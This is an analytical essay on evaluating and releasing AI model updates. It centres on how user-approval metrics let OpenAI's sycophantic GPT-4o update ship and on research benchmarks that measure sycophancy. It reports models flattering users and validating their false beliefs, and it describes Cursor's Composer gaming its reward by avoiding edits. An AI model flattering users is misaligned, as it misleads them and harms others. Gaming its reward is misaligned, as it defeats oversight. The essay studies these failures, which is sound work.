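*Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a two-week staged rollout in which xAI silently gave preliminary versions of the model to a growing share of users and ran blind preference comparisons on live traffic. The new model won 64.78% of the comparisons. xAI then released the model fully, although the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy had risen from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% or 23%, depending on the mode. More stages wouldn't have changed the decision unless sycophancy had been one of the criteria for moving to the next stage.

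### Fast rollback

Noticing that something is wrong with a new model takes longer than switching back to the old one, which is quick if the company has kept it running. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version of its autocomplete model and collect the data for the next one.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, is a good example. Users of its coding tool, Claude Code, complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three causes:

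| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. None of the changes altered the model's parameters, so going back to an older model would not have fixed the problem. A company therefore needs to save the whole configuration, including instructions and settings, and be able to restore each part separately. For any change that might make the model less capable, Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts, broader evaluations and "soak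 periods", in which the change must run for a while before the rollout continues.

Rollback is also limited when a company trains each model on conversations with the previous one, as Meta and Cursor do, because restoring the old model doesn't remove the bad model's conversations from the training data. If the withdrawn model was sycophantic, the next one could learn sycophancy from users who enjoyed it, unless the company excludes data from that period.

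### Validity checks

The check for sample ratio mismatch carries over unchanged, and a slow model can trigger it just as large photographs can.

Teams also have to confirm that people in the treatment group got the intended system. A reply depends on the model, the system prompt, the parts of the conversation passed to the model and any other experiments running at the same time. At Anthropic, two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. The bug also got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by staff. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. Recording the full configuration with every reply would also help, because analysts could then compare only replies from the intended setup.

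Offline evaluations need checking for test prompts that were also in the training data, because a high score on those prompts may reflect memorisation. Meta keeps the conversations it uses for evaluation completely separate from those it uses for training.

### The same metrics for every release

GitHub reports the same three metrics for each release of its edit-prediction model. In the A/B test of the November 2025 version, the model showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the one it replaced. The acceptance rate rose by 26.5%, and the rate at which developers hid suggestions fell by 25.6%. If the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept, they accepted about 4.5% fewer in total (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.955). The change may well be worthwhile, since developers had complained about too many suggestions, but the acceptance rate alone would greatly overstate the improvement.

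Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, too often to run a week-long A/B test on every version. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can ship a new version every five hours. It runs offline evaluations on each version and deploys it if nothing has got significantly worse. Cursor has also published A/B test results in which the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

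Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Monitoring showed that the number of edits was dropping, and Cursor changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, because people trying to get work done will notice it. This is convincing for code that doesn't run, but much less so for flattery, which users may not recognise as a fault.

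Running the same tests every time helps only if they are broad enough. Anthropic tested its instruction to keep replies short for several weeks and found no regressions. After complaints, it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Companies also change their metrics over time, which makes releases hard to compare. Nie and colleagues publish results for each version, but they report positive sentiment and instruction violations only up to V8, the first version after the public launch. xAI still had a sycophancy test in a later release, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. But while testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that it had run earlier evaluations of refusals of harmful requests only on English prompts, so the old and new figures weren't comparable. The simplest solution is to rerun the outgoing model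 alongside the new one whenever the prompts or the judge change, so that both are compared on the same test.

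## Why did users' approval let a sycophantic model through?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users had liked the new version in an A/B test, but the company began to withdraw it three days after the release because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

There are two detailed accounts of the episode. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on what staff had noticed before the launch.

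### OpenAI's account

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including better use of ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes give a reply a thumbs-up because it agrees with them.

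OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An invented example shows how adjustments that are harmless separately can encourage flattery when combined. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering reply and the thumbs signal adds two. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, flattery scores −0.4 points (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1), so training discourages it. If a second adjustment moves another 20% of the weight to signals that favour flattery just as much, flattery scores +0.2 points (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1), so training encourages it.

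Before release, the new model went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
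| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI describes only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch. They mostly covered what a malicious person could do with the model, not how it answers ordinary users, such as someone asking whether to open a café. The company also evaluated hallucination and deception, but more to track progress than to stop a launch. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

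The expert testers therefore gave the only warning. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few people had a bad feeling about it. It launched because the users in the A/B test had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision. (It has since promised to treat such behaviour as launch-blocking.)

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day, which left little time for checks at each step. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. By Sunday the problem was clear. To reduce the damage, the company that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model gets with every conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

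### What employees told The New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then tested them on users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

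In its account, OpenAI says its A/B tests measure usage patterns but doesn't report whether HH increased return visits. So the claim about daily returns depends on what the four employees said.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH. One member said the team found it off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

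Both accounts could be true, because staff may have complained to each other about the model's flattery without anyone recording it as a formal test result. In that case, OpenAI had the information it needed but no procedure that made it count in the launch decision.

The accounts also differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause: training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI says each of the changes may have contributed. If OpenAI is right, removing the thumbs signal might not have been enough to fix HH.

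After the release, ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". These complaints spread because people could see each other's examples. Users in an A/B test normally see only their own conversations, so it is harder for them to recognise a compliment as flattery when they don't know that everyone else got one too.

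OpenAI went back only as far as GG, a version from late March, because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. But GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. An A/B test compares a new model only with the one already in use, so if HH's control group used GG, the test measured how much more flattering HH was than a model that already flattered people.

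### Why a better success metric would not have helped

When a bug in Bing's search results raised both searches and revenue, Bing could avoid relying on those misleading metrics by counting how often users came back. HH apparently did well on that measure too. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at return visits because they show that people find ChatGPT useful. Bing also assumed that people come back because a product is useful, but that assumption is less safe for a chatbot, because flattery can bring people back too.

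A little algebra shows why this is hard to fix. Suppose an update changes a model's usefulness by *u* and its flattery by *f*. Users approve of both, but flattery does them harm:

$$\text{approval} = u + a f \qquad\qquad \text{benefit} = u - h f$$

Suppose each unit of flattery raises users' approval by *a* = 0.5 and harms them by *h* = 1. An update that adds 1.5 units of usefulness and no flattery raises both approval and users' benefit by 1.5. An update that adds 0.5 units of usefulness and 2 of flattery also raises approval by 1.5, but leaves users 1.5 units worse off. A company that measures only approval can't tell these updates apart.

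Replacing one measure of approval with another doesn't solve the problem if *a* is positive for both. Flattery may raise thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and daily returns. Their agreement may then look like strong evidence, even though they share the same error.

If flattery alone brings more users back, a larger test is more likely to show a statistically significant improvement, so the company is more likely to launch a harmful update.

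Testing several candidates adds to the pressure. Imagine five versions whose usefulness and flattery vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1, and count equally towards approval. The expected maximum of five draws from a normal distribution is 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the most popular version will on average have an excess of flattery of

$$\frac{1.163}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.82$$

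standard deviations. It will also be 0.82 standard deviations more useful, so the contest isn't worthless. But the company gets the flattery along with the usefulness, even if nobody intended any of the versions to flatter.

HH had a further problem, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings in both training and testing. If a model is trained to earn thumbs-up and then gets more of them from real users, this shows that the training worked but is little evidence that the model is better. Meta's A/B test revealed V12's weakness because the test used a different measure from training.

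A company can solve the problem only by measuring *f* directly. In the example, a sycophancy score would distinguish the two updates that had the same approval. Subtracting a penalty for flattery from the approval score would require a good estimate of *h*, which nobody has, whereas a guardrail needs only a limit on how much flattery may increase.

### Do people prefer sycophantic chatbots?

HH differed from earlier versions in many ways, so its A/B test can't show how much of its popularity came from flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that varied sycophancy, with 2,405 people in the United States.

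In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either defended or criticised what they had done. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

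The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
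| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. If a company treated the live chat as an A/B test, with response quality and intention to return as its success metrics, it would launch the sycophantic chatbot. It would find the harm only if it had also asked about making amends. The 95% confidence interval for that question runs from −0.75 to −0.22, so the chatbot would have failed a guardrail with a margin of 0.2 points.

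Participants also had trouble recognising sycophancy. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), users of the sycophantic chatbot mentioned objectivity about as often as users of the critical one. Asking users whether a model is honest would therefore be a poor test for sycophancy.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Cheng and colleagues left one out because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. According to the earlier version, they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People may simply dislike a chatbot that condemns them whatever they say. In the live chats, nobody knew who had really been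 at fault, so some participants may have been right to think they had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured what participants intended to do after one conversation, whereas a company can observe whether users return.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The sycophantic chatbot would therefore have done much better if a company had asked users which chatbot they preferred than if it had asked which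 gave the most useful advice.

Sycophancy also has several parts, and people react to them differently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People trusted a chatbot less when they found it more obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and more when it seemed more excited (about +0.25). Uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust. A company that trains for trust might therefore remove the grovelling that HH was mocked for but keep the uncritical agreement, which is probably the more harmful part.

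*CompanionSim* (2026) found that participants rated chatbots that behaved like companions, for example by claiming a relationship with the user, as slightly less likable and less trustworthy than chatbots that didn't. The effect came mainly from women and older participants. The study concerns companionship rather than sycophancy, but it suggests that average approval can hide large differences between groups of users.

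### How users rate real conversations

Researchers knew about this risk well before HH. Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, published by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in 2023, examines how models tend to give answers that users rate favourably instead of accurate ones.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later studied real users' conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" a user by giving her false beliefs, replacing her moral judgement, or leading her to act against her values. In a typical case, a user asks whether her partner is manipulative and gets a confident yes. Anthropic says that sycophantic validation is the most common way these conversations could distort a user's picture of reality.

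The researchers used a model judge to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. For example, some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". When users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

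This is useful evidence about a remedy OpenAI proposed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Later ratings should help when someone regrets sending a message. They will do much less for a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy, because she still thinks the chatbot was right. In the earlier equation, waiting can make *a* negative for some kinds of harm, but *a* stays positive for others.

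The data are limited because few people rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. A rating also applies to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show whether the same user would have preferred a more careful answer. People might rate conversations about relationships highly for reasons unrelated to disempowerment, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area.

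They also tested whether a more carefully built reward signal has the same bias as raw ratings. They wrote 360 prompts that invite disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. A preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, then picked the best reply from samples of increasing size. If the model favoured disempowering replies, it would pick them more often as the sample grew. The share of disempowering picks barely rose or fell.

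So this preference model seems much less biased toward flattery than users' thumbs ratings, but it doesn't correct their bias. In the invented training example, the primary signal took a point off flattering replies, so flattery raised the total reward only when the signals that favoured it had more than a third of the weight. If the primary signal were neutral, flattery would raise the total reward with any weight on thumbs ratings.

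### Evidence against the worry

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, most with real money at stake. In one, they decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a substantial amount. They then either decided straight away or first talked for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

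The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. It probably brought users' choices closer together because it also gave them useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

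The more sycophantic chatbot removed most or all of this moderating effect, but it didn't push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Users found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already provide close to the amount of validation people like best. They also compared 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

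This is good news about chatbots in general, but a launch gate has to test whether the new version is worse than the chatbot the company already has. Comparing the more sycophantic chatbot only with no chatbot would show no significant harm. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, though, it took away a benefit that users already had, and a guardrail should count that as a loss.

The finding on enjoyment is harder to reconcile with HH. If people dislike extra sycophancy, an A/B test should be able to detect that. Perhaps HH was popular because of its other improvements. But the decisions in this experiment were also mostly about money, forecasts and small games, and few people need praise for their estimate of a tax bill. They may want it more when they discuss a business they have dreamed of for years or a quarrel with a sister. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats discussed personal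 conflicts like that quarrel, and they preferred the chatbot that took their side.

The experiments suggest that users' approval is an unreliable check on sycophancy. Users can disapprove of sycophancy when the flattery is obvious or gets in the way of a task, but approve of it when the subject is personal. An A/B test that averages over tax questions and family quarrels could therefore favour or penalise a sycophantic model, depending on what users discussed. The lack of a trend across models isn't very reassuring, because companies may be deliberately limiting sycophancy that their metrics would favour.

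### When may a company overrule its users?

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder and felt as if they had lost a friend.

These users have a serious objection to having their approval discounted. An adult who wants encouragement after a bad day isn't making a mistake, and a company that discounts her thumbs-up replaces her taste with its own. The alternative measures aren't neutral either. In Sharma and colleagues' study, one language model judged which conversations with another were disempowering. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may have a lasting wish to defer to others, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Anthropic also points out that users in these conversations usually ask for what they get, with questions such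 as "what should I do?"

Companies can reduce the conflict by treating warmth separately from agreement. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour. A warm tone had no significant effect. A chatbot can therefore tell the café owner kindly that she should try a market stall first. OpenAI has moved some way towards this by letting users choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". It had argued in its first statement on GPT-4o that no single default could suit 500 million people a week.

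But some people want the agreement itself, and a friendlier voice won't satisfy them. Whether a company may refuse them depends partly on what they think they are getting. If a user asks for uncritical support and knows that is what she's getting, the company should usually respect her choice. A user who asks for an honest opinion, gets flattery and describes it as objective hasn't chosen flattery. When she gives it a thumbs-up, she is approving an honest opinion she didn't receive. The case for overruling her is even stronger if people in her position tend to regret what they did next.

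Even if every user knowingly preferred the sycophantic model, the company would still have a reason to limit it, because its replies can also harm people other than the user. In the experiments with imagined disputes, participants wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. The person who doesn't get an apology isn't part of the A/B test and can't rate the model's reply.

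Companies have their own reasons not to overrule users. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on both sycophancy and user retention.

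## Can sycophancy be measured well enough to serve as a guardrail?

A company can measure some sycophantic behaviours well enough to tell whether a new model is clearly worse than the old one. But it can't yet measure sycophancy as a whole with one number, as it can page load time. Load time is measured in seconds, and longer is worse, whereas agreement is bad only when the user is wrong. A model should agree with someone who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and disagree with someone who says it's Sydney.

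A guardrail metric also needs an accepted definition, enough sensitivity to detect a small deterioration, and results that are comparable across releases.

Researchers don't agree on how to define sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "fragmented construct". *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) mentions one group that renamed its subject from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts two months apart. The choice of definition can reverse a model's ranking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on the SycEval benchmark and the least on another, ELEPHANT. SycEval mainly tests whether a model gives way on facts, while ELEPHANT tests whether the model protects the user's self-image.

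A company can set guardrails for sycophancy before researchers agree about it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes agreement with a factual claim, with a judgement and with an emotion, and a company could set a separate guardrail for each.

### Giving way on factual questions

Factual sycophancy is the easiest kind to test because the right answer is known. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in this way:

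1. They asked a model multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and kept the ones it answered correctly.
2. For each question, they used another model to find the most plausible wrong answer.
3. They asked the question again, adding that the user believed the wrong answer.
4. They counted how often the model switched to it.

For example, a model might correctly say that Jupiter has the shortest day of any planet. The tester then asks again and adds, "I believe it's Saturn." Saturn's day is slightly longer, so if the model switches to Saturn, it has abandoned a correct answer to agree with the tester.

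The models deferred to users, but they did so far more often when the same false claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. Telling the model that the user would see its answer, rather than only an independent grader, also made little difference. The test therefore seems to measure mostly how readily a model accepts claims in its prompt. Still, an unsupported claim had somewhat more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

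Testing whether a model resists false claims is a useful guardrail for a model that answers medical or legal questions, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the release of HH, the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew. People complained about HH's praise and validation, and a model can resist false claims while calling every user's business plan brilliant.

### Taking the user's side

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for cases with no factual answer. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A model is socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much.

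The benchmark covers four behaviours. Validation is reassuring the user that her feelings or views are justified. Indirectness is hedging when she needs clear advice. Framing is accepting a doubtful assumption, for example by suggesting a colour scheme for the cold-soup café without asking who will come in winter. Moral sycophancy is taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

For the first three behaviours, a model judge (GPT-4o) marks each reply as sycophantic (1) or not (0). The score compares the model with people who answered the same *n* prompts:

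$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left(s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p)\right)$$

A score of 0.45 means that the model showed the behaviour 45 percentage points more often than people did.

Measuring moral sycophancy doesn't require a judge. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all from cases in which other users had cleared the writer. They had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other side's perspective. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that her mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. The model being tested must give a one-word verdict on each post. If it clears both writers, it counts as morally sycophantic.

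The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested told both sides they were not at fault in an average of 48% of pairs. The table compares two OpenAI models. Its first three rows use posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o (November 2024) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, compared with people | +76 points | +45 points |
| Indirectness, compared with people | +87 points | +25 points |
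| Accepting the user's framing, compared with people | +34 points | +41 points |
| Clearing both sides of a conflict | 40% of pairs | 22% of pairs |

GPT-5 did much better on three measures and somewhat worse on framing. An average of the four would hide the decline, so a launch gate should test them separately.

Of the four measures, the paired test makes it clearest which direction of change is bad. Validation and indirectness can be ordinary kindness or politeness, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* found that the qualities that make a chatbot seem empathetic overlap with those that make it seem sycophantic. The paired test also works whether a model's moral standards are strict or lenient, because it checks only whether the verdict depends on who is asking.

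But clearing both sides is inconsistent only if one of them must be at fault. Someone could reasonably think that neither the mother nor the teenager did anything wrong, and the one-word format doesn't allow that answer. The rewritten posts are also unreliable. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* found that 52% of them had lost important details, and that using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 points.

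### How reliable are the judge and the score?

In the original validation of ELEPHANT, the model judge agreed with the majority of three expert annotators at least 83% of the time. When Klem and Peters later used the same judge and instructions on newer models, it agreed with individual annotators only 59–70% of the time across 100 replies. It marked 53% of those replies as accepting the user's framing, whereas the two annotators marked 31% and 36%.

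The annotators agreed on only 74–83% of the labels, so the definitions are part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues' experts were more consistent, perhaps because they had first discussed their disagreements in a pilot round.

If the judge is equally biased on the old and new models, most of that bias cancels out when a company compares them. But a new model may use phrases that the judge wrongly labels as flattery, or flatter in a way the judge misses. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's labels for every release.

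Repeated runs are more reassuring, because the overall rates barely changed. Klem and Peters sent each prompt to the chatbots three times, and no rate in the study varied by as much as three points. Claude's indirectness rate, for instance, was 63.9%, 64.0% and 64.9%. The judge gave all three replies the same label in only 76% of cases, but these differences largely cancelled out over 1,000 prompts.

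A test of that size can easily detect a ten-point rise in sycophancy, but not a one-point rise. If the old model's rate is 40% and the company will accept a rise of up to two points, a non-inferiority test with 80% power needs about 7,400 prompts per model. It needs fewer if both models answer the same prompts. Running these prompts is much easier than recruiting users for an A/B test, because the company can do it before anyone sees the new model.

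A baseline score can also be too high to work as a guardrail. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT validated users in about 96% of replies. If OpenAI allowed that rate to rise by up to five points, no future model could fail, because failing would require a rate above 100%.

### Separating flattery from reasonable updating

A user's opinion can be evidence. If the café owner has run three successful restaurants and thinks her location is good, a model should probably give a slightly more optimistic answer. A test that counts every changed answer as sycophancy would penalise this.

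*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by asking a model for the same probability in three ways. Suppose the question is whether a negotiation will end in a deal. The model answers 60% when it sees only the evidence, 65% when it is also told that someone called Maria believes there will be a deal, and 75% when the user instead says "I believe there will be a deal". The rise from 60% to 65% shows how much the model responds to anyone's opinion, and the further rise to 75% shows the extra weight it gives to the user's.

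BASIL measures that extra weight as a change in log odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} - \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.48$$

A score of zero means the model treats the user like anyone else. Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest model in the study, scored 0.07, which would move a probability of 50% to just under 52%. A much weaker model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, scored 1.16, which would move it to 76%.

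The results for GPT-4o mini show why the middle step matters. The total shift from evidence alone to the user's opinion was 0.40, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 60%. A simple before-and-after test would count the whole shift as sycophancy, but only 0.075 of it depended on the opinion being the user's. Atwell and colleagues note that a prompt that mentions only Maria's opinion may hint that the user agrees with her, so the correction may remove slightly too much.

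They also ask whether the user's opinion makes the model less rational. To do this, they get the model's own estimates of how likely an outcome *X* is, and how likely the evidence *E* would be with and without it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should reach:

$$P(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \text{not } X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

Suppose a model estimates that a negotiation has a 50% chance of success, and that a friendly email would arrive in 60% of negotiations that succeed and 30% of those that fail. After such an email, its estimate should rise to 67%. If the estimate rises only to 55%, and then to 65% once the user expresses optimism, sycophancy has accidentally moved it closer to the correct answer.

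In the experiments, sycophancy usually reduced a model's error when the model had reacted too weakly to the evidence, and usually increased it when the model had reacted too strongly. Error is therefore a poor guardrail for sycophancy, because a more sycophantic model can have a lower error. The log-odds score is a better fit for this purpose because its direction is clearer.

Even that score depends heavily on the testing procedure. When Atwell and colleagues sampled five answers for each question instead of one, the small Llama model's score fell from 1.16 to 0.35, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.07 to 0.12. A company that changes the procedure between releases could mistake the resulting shift in score for an improvement in the model.

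### Estimating sycophancy on live traffic

All these tests use prompts that researchers chose. To find out how often users actually receive sycophantic replies, a company can draw a random sample of replies from each group in an A/B test and have a model judge label them. It then needs to correct for the judge's mistakes, which it can estimate by having people label some of the same replies:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

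Imagine a judge that catches 80% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If it flags 6% of the old model's replies, the true rate is (6 − 2) / (80 − 2), or about 5.1%. If it flags 3% of the new model's replies, the true rate is about 1.3%. The number of flags has halved, but sycophancy has fallen by 75%. (Judge errors also make the estimate noisier, so the company needs a larger sample.)

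OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) measures sycophancy both on a fixed set of prompts and in live traffic. On the fixed prompts, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on live traffic, the main GPT-5 model's rate of sycophancy was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

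The offline score fell by 64% and the rate on live traffic fell by 69%, so the two methods agree fairly well. But OpenAI published only the relative change for live traffic, which could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. A company needs the absolute rates to set a guardrail in percentage points.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If a similar judge produced the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well with that kind of judge. The ELEPHANT results are a useful check because they come from a different test. They support the claim that GPT-5 improved, but the improvement is less uniform than OpenAI's figures suggest.

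OpenAI has since published live-traffic measurements for related risks. Its system card for GPT-5.1 includes early online results for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated the rate of disallowed content in user traffic with identifying details removed. A company could measure sycophancy in a similar way before release.

Sycophancy figures from different companies aren't comparable. xAI reported 19–23% for Grok 4.1 and OpenAI reported 0.052 for GPT-5, but they used different prompts and scoring methods, so the figures don't show which model is more sycophantic.

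### Why an offline score can misstate what users receive

Offline tests often contain a much higher share of difficult conversations than real traffic does. OpenAI built its evaluations of emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Because of this difference, the offline score can rise while the live rate falls. Suppose a new model becomes more sycophantic about personal conflicts, from 10% of replies to 20%, and less sycophantic about everything else, from 4% to 3%. If half of the test prompts concern personal conflicts, the offline score rises from 7% to 11.5%. If only 5% of real conversations concern them, the live rate falls from 4.3% to about 3.9%.

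Both figures are correct, but a guardrail on the live average would pass a model that had become twice as sycophantic in the conversations where flattery may do the most harm. The company should therefore set separate limits for important subjects.

The offline test may also use a different system from the one users see. Researchers usually reach models through a developer interface (API), which lets a program send prompts directly. Most people use a chat website or app, where the company may add its own instructions, safety systems and memory. Klem and Peters gave the same prompts to four models through both interfaces in April and May 2026, and the results differed considerably:

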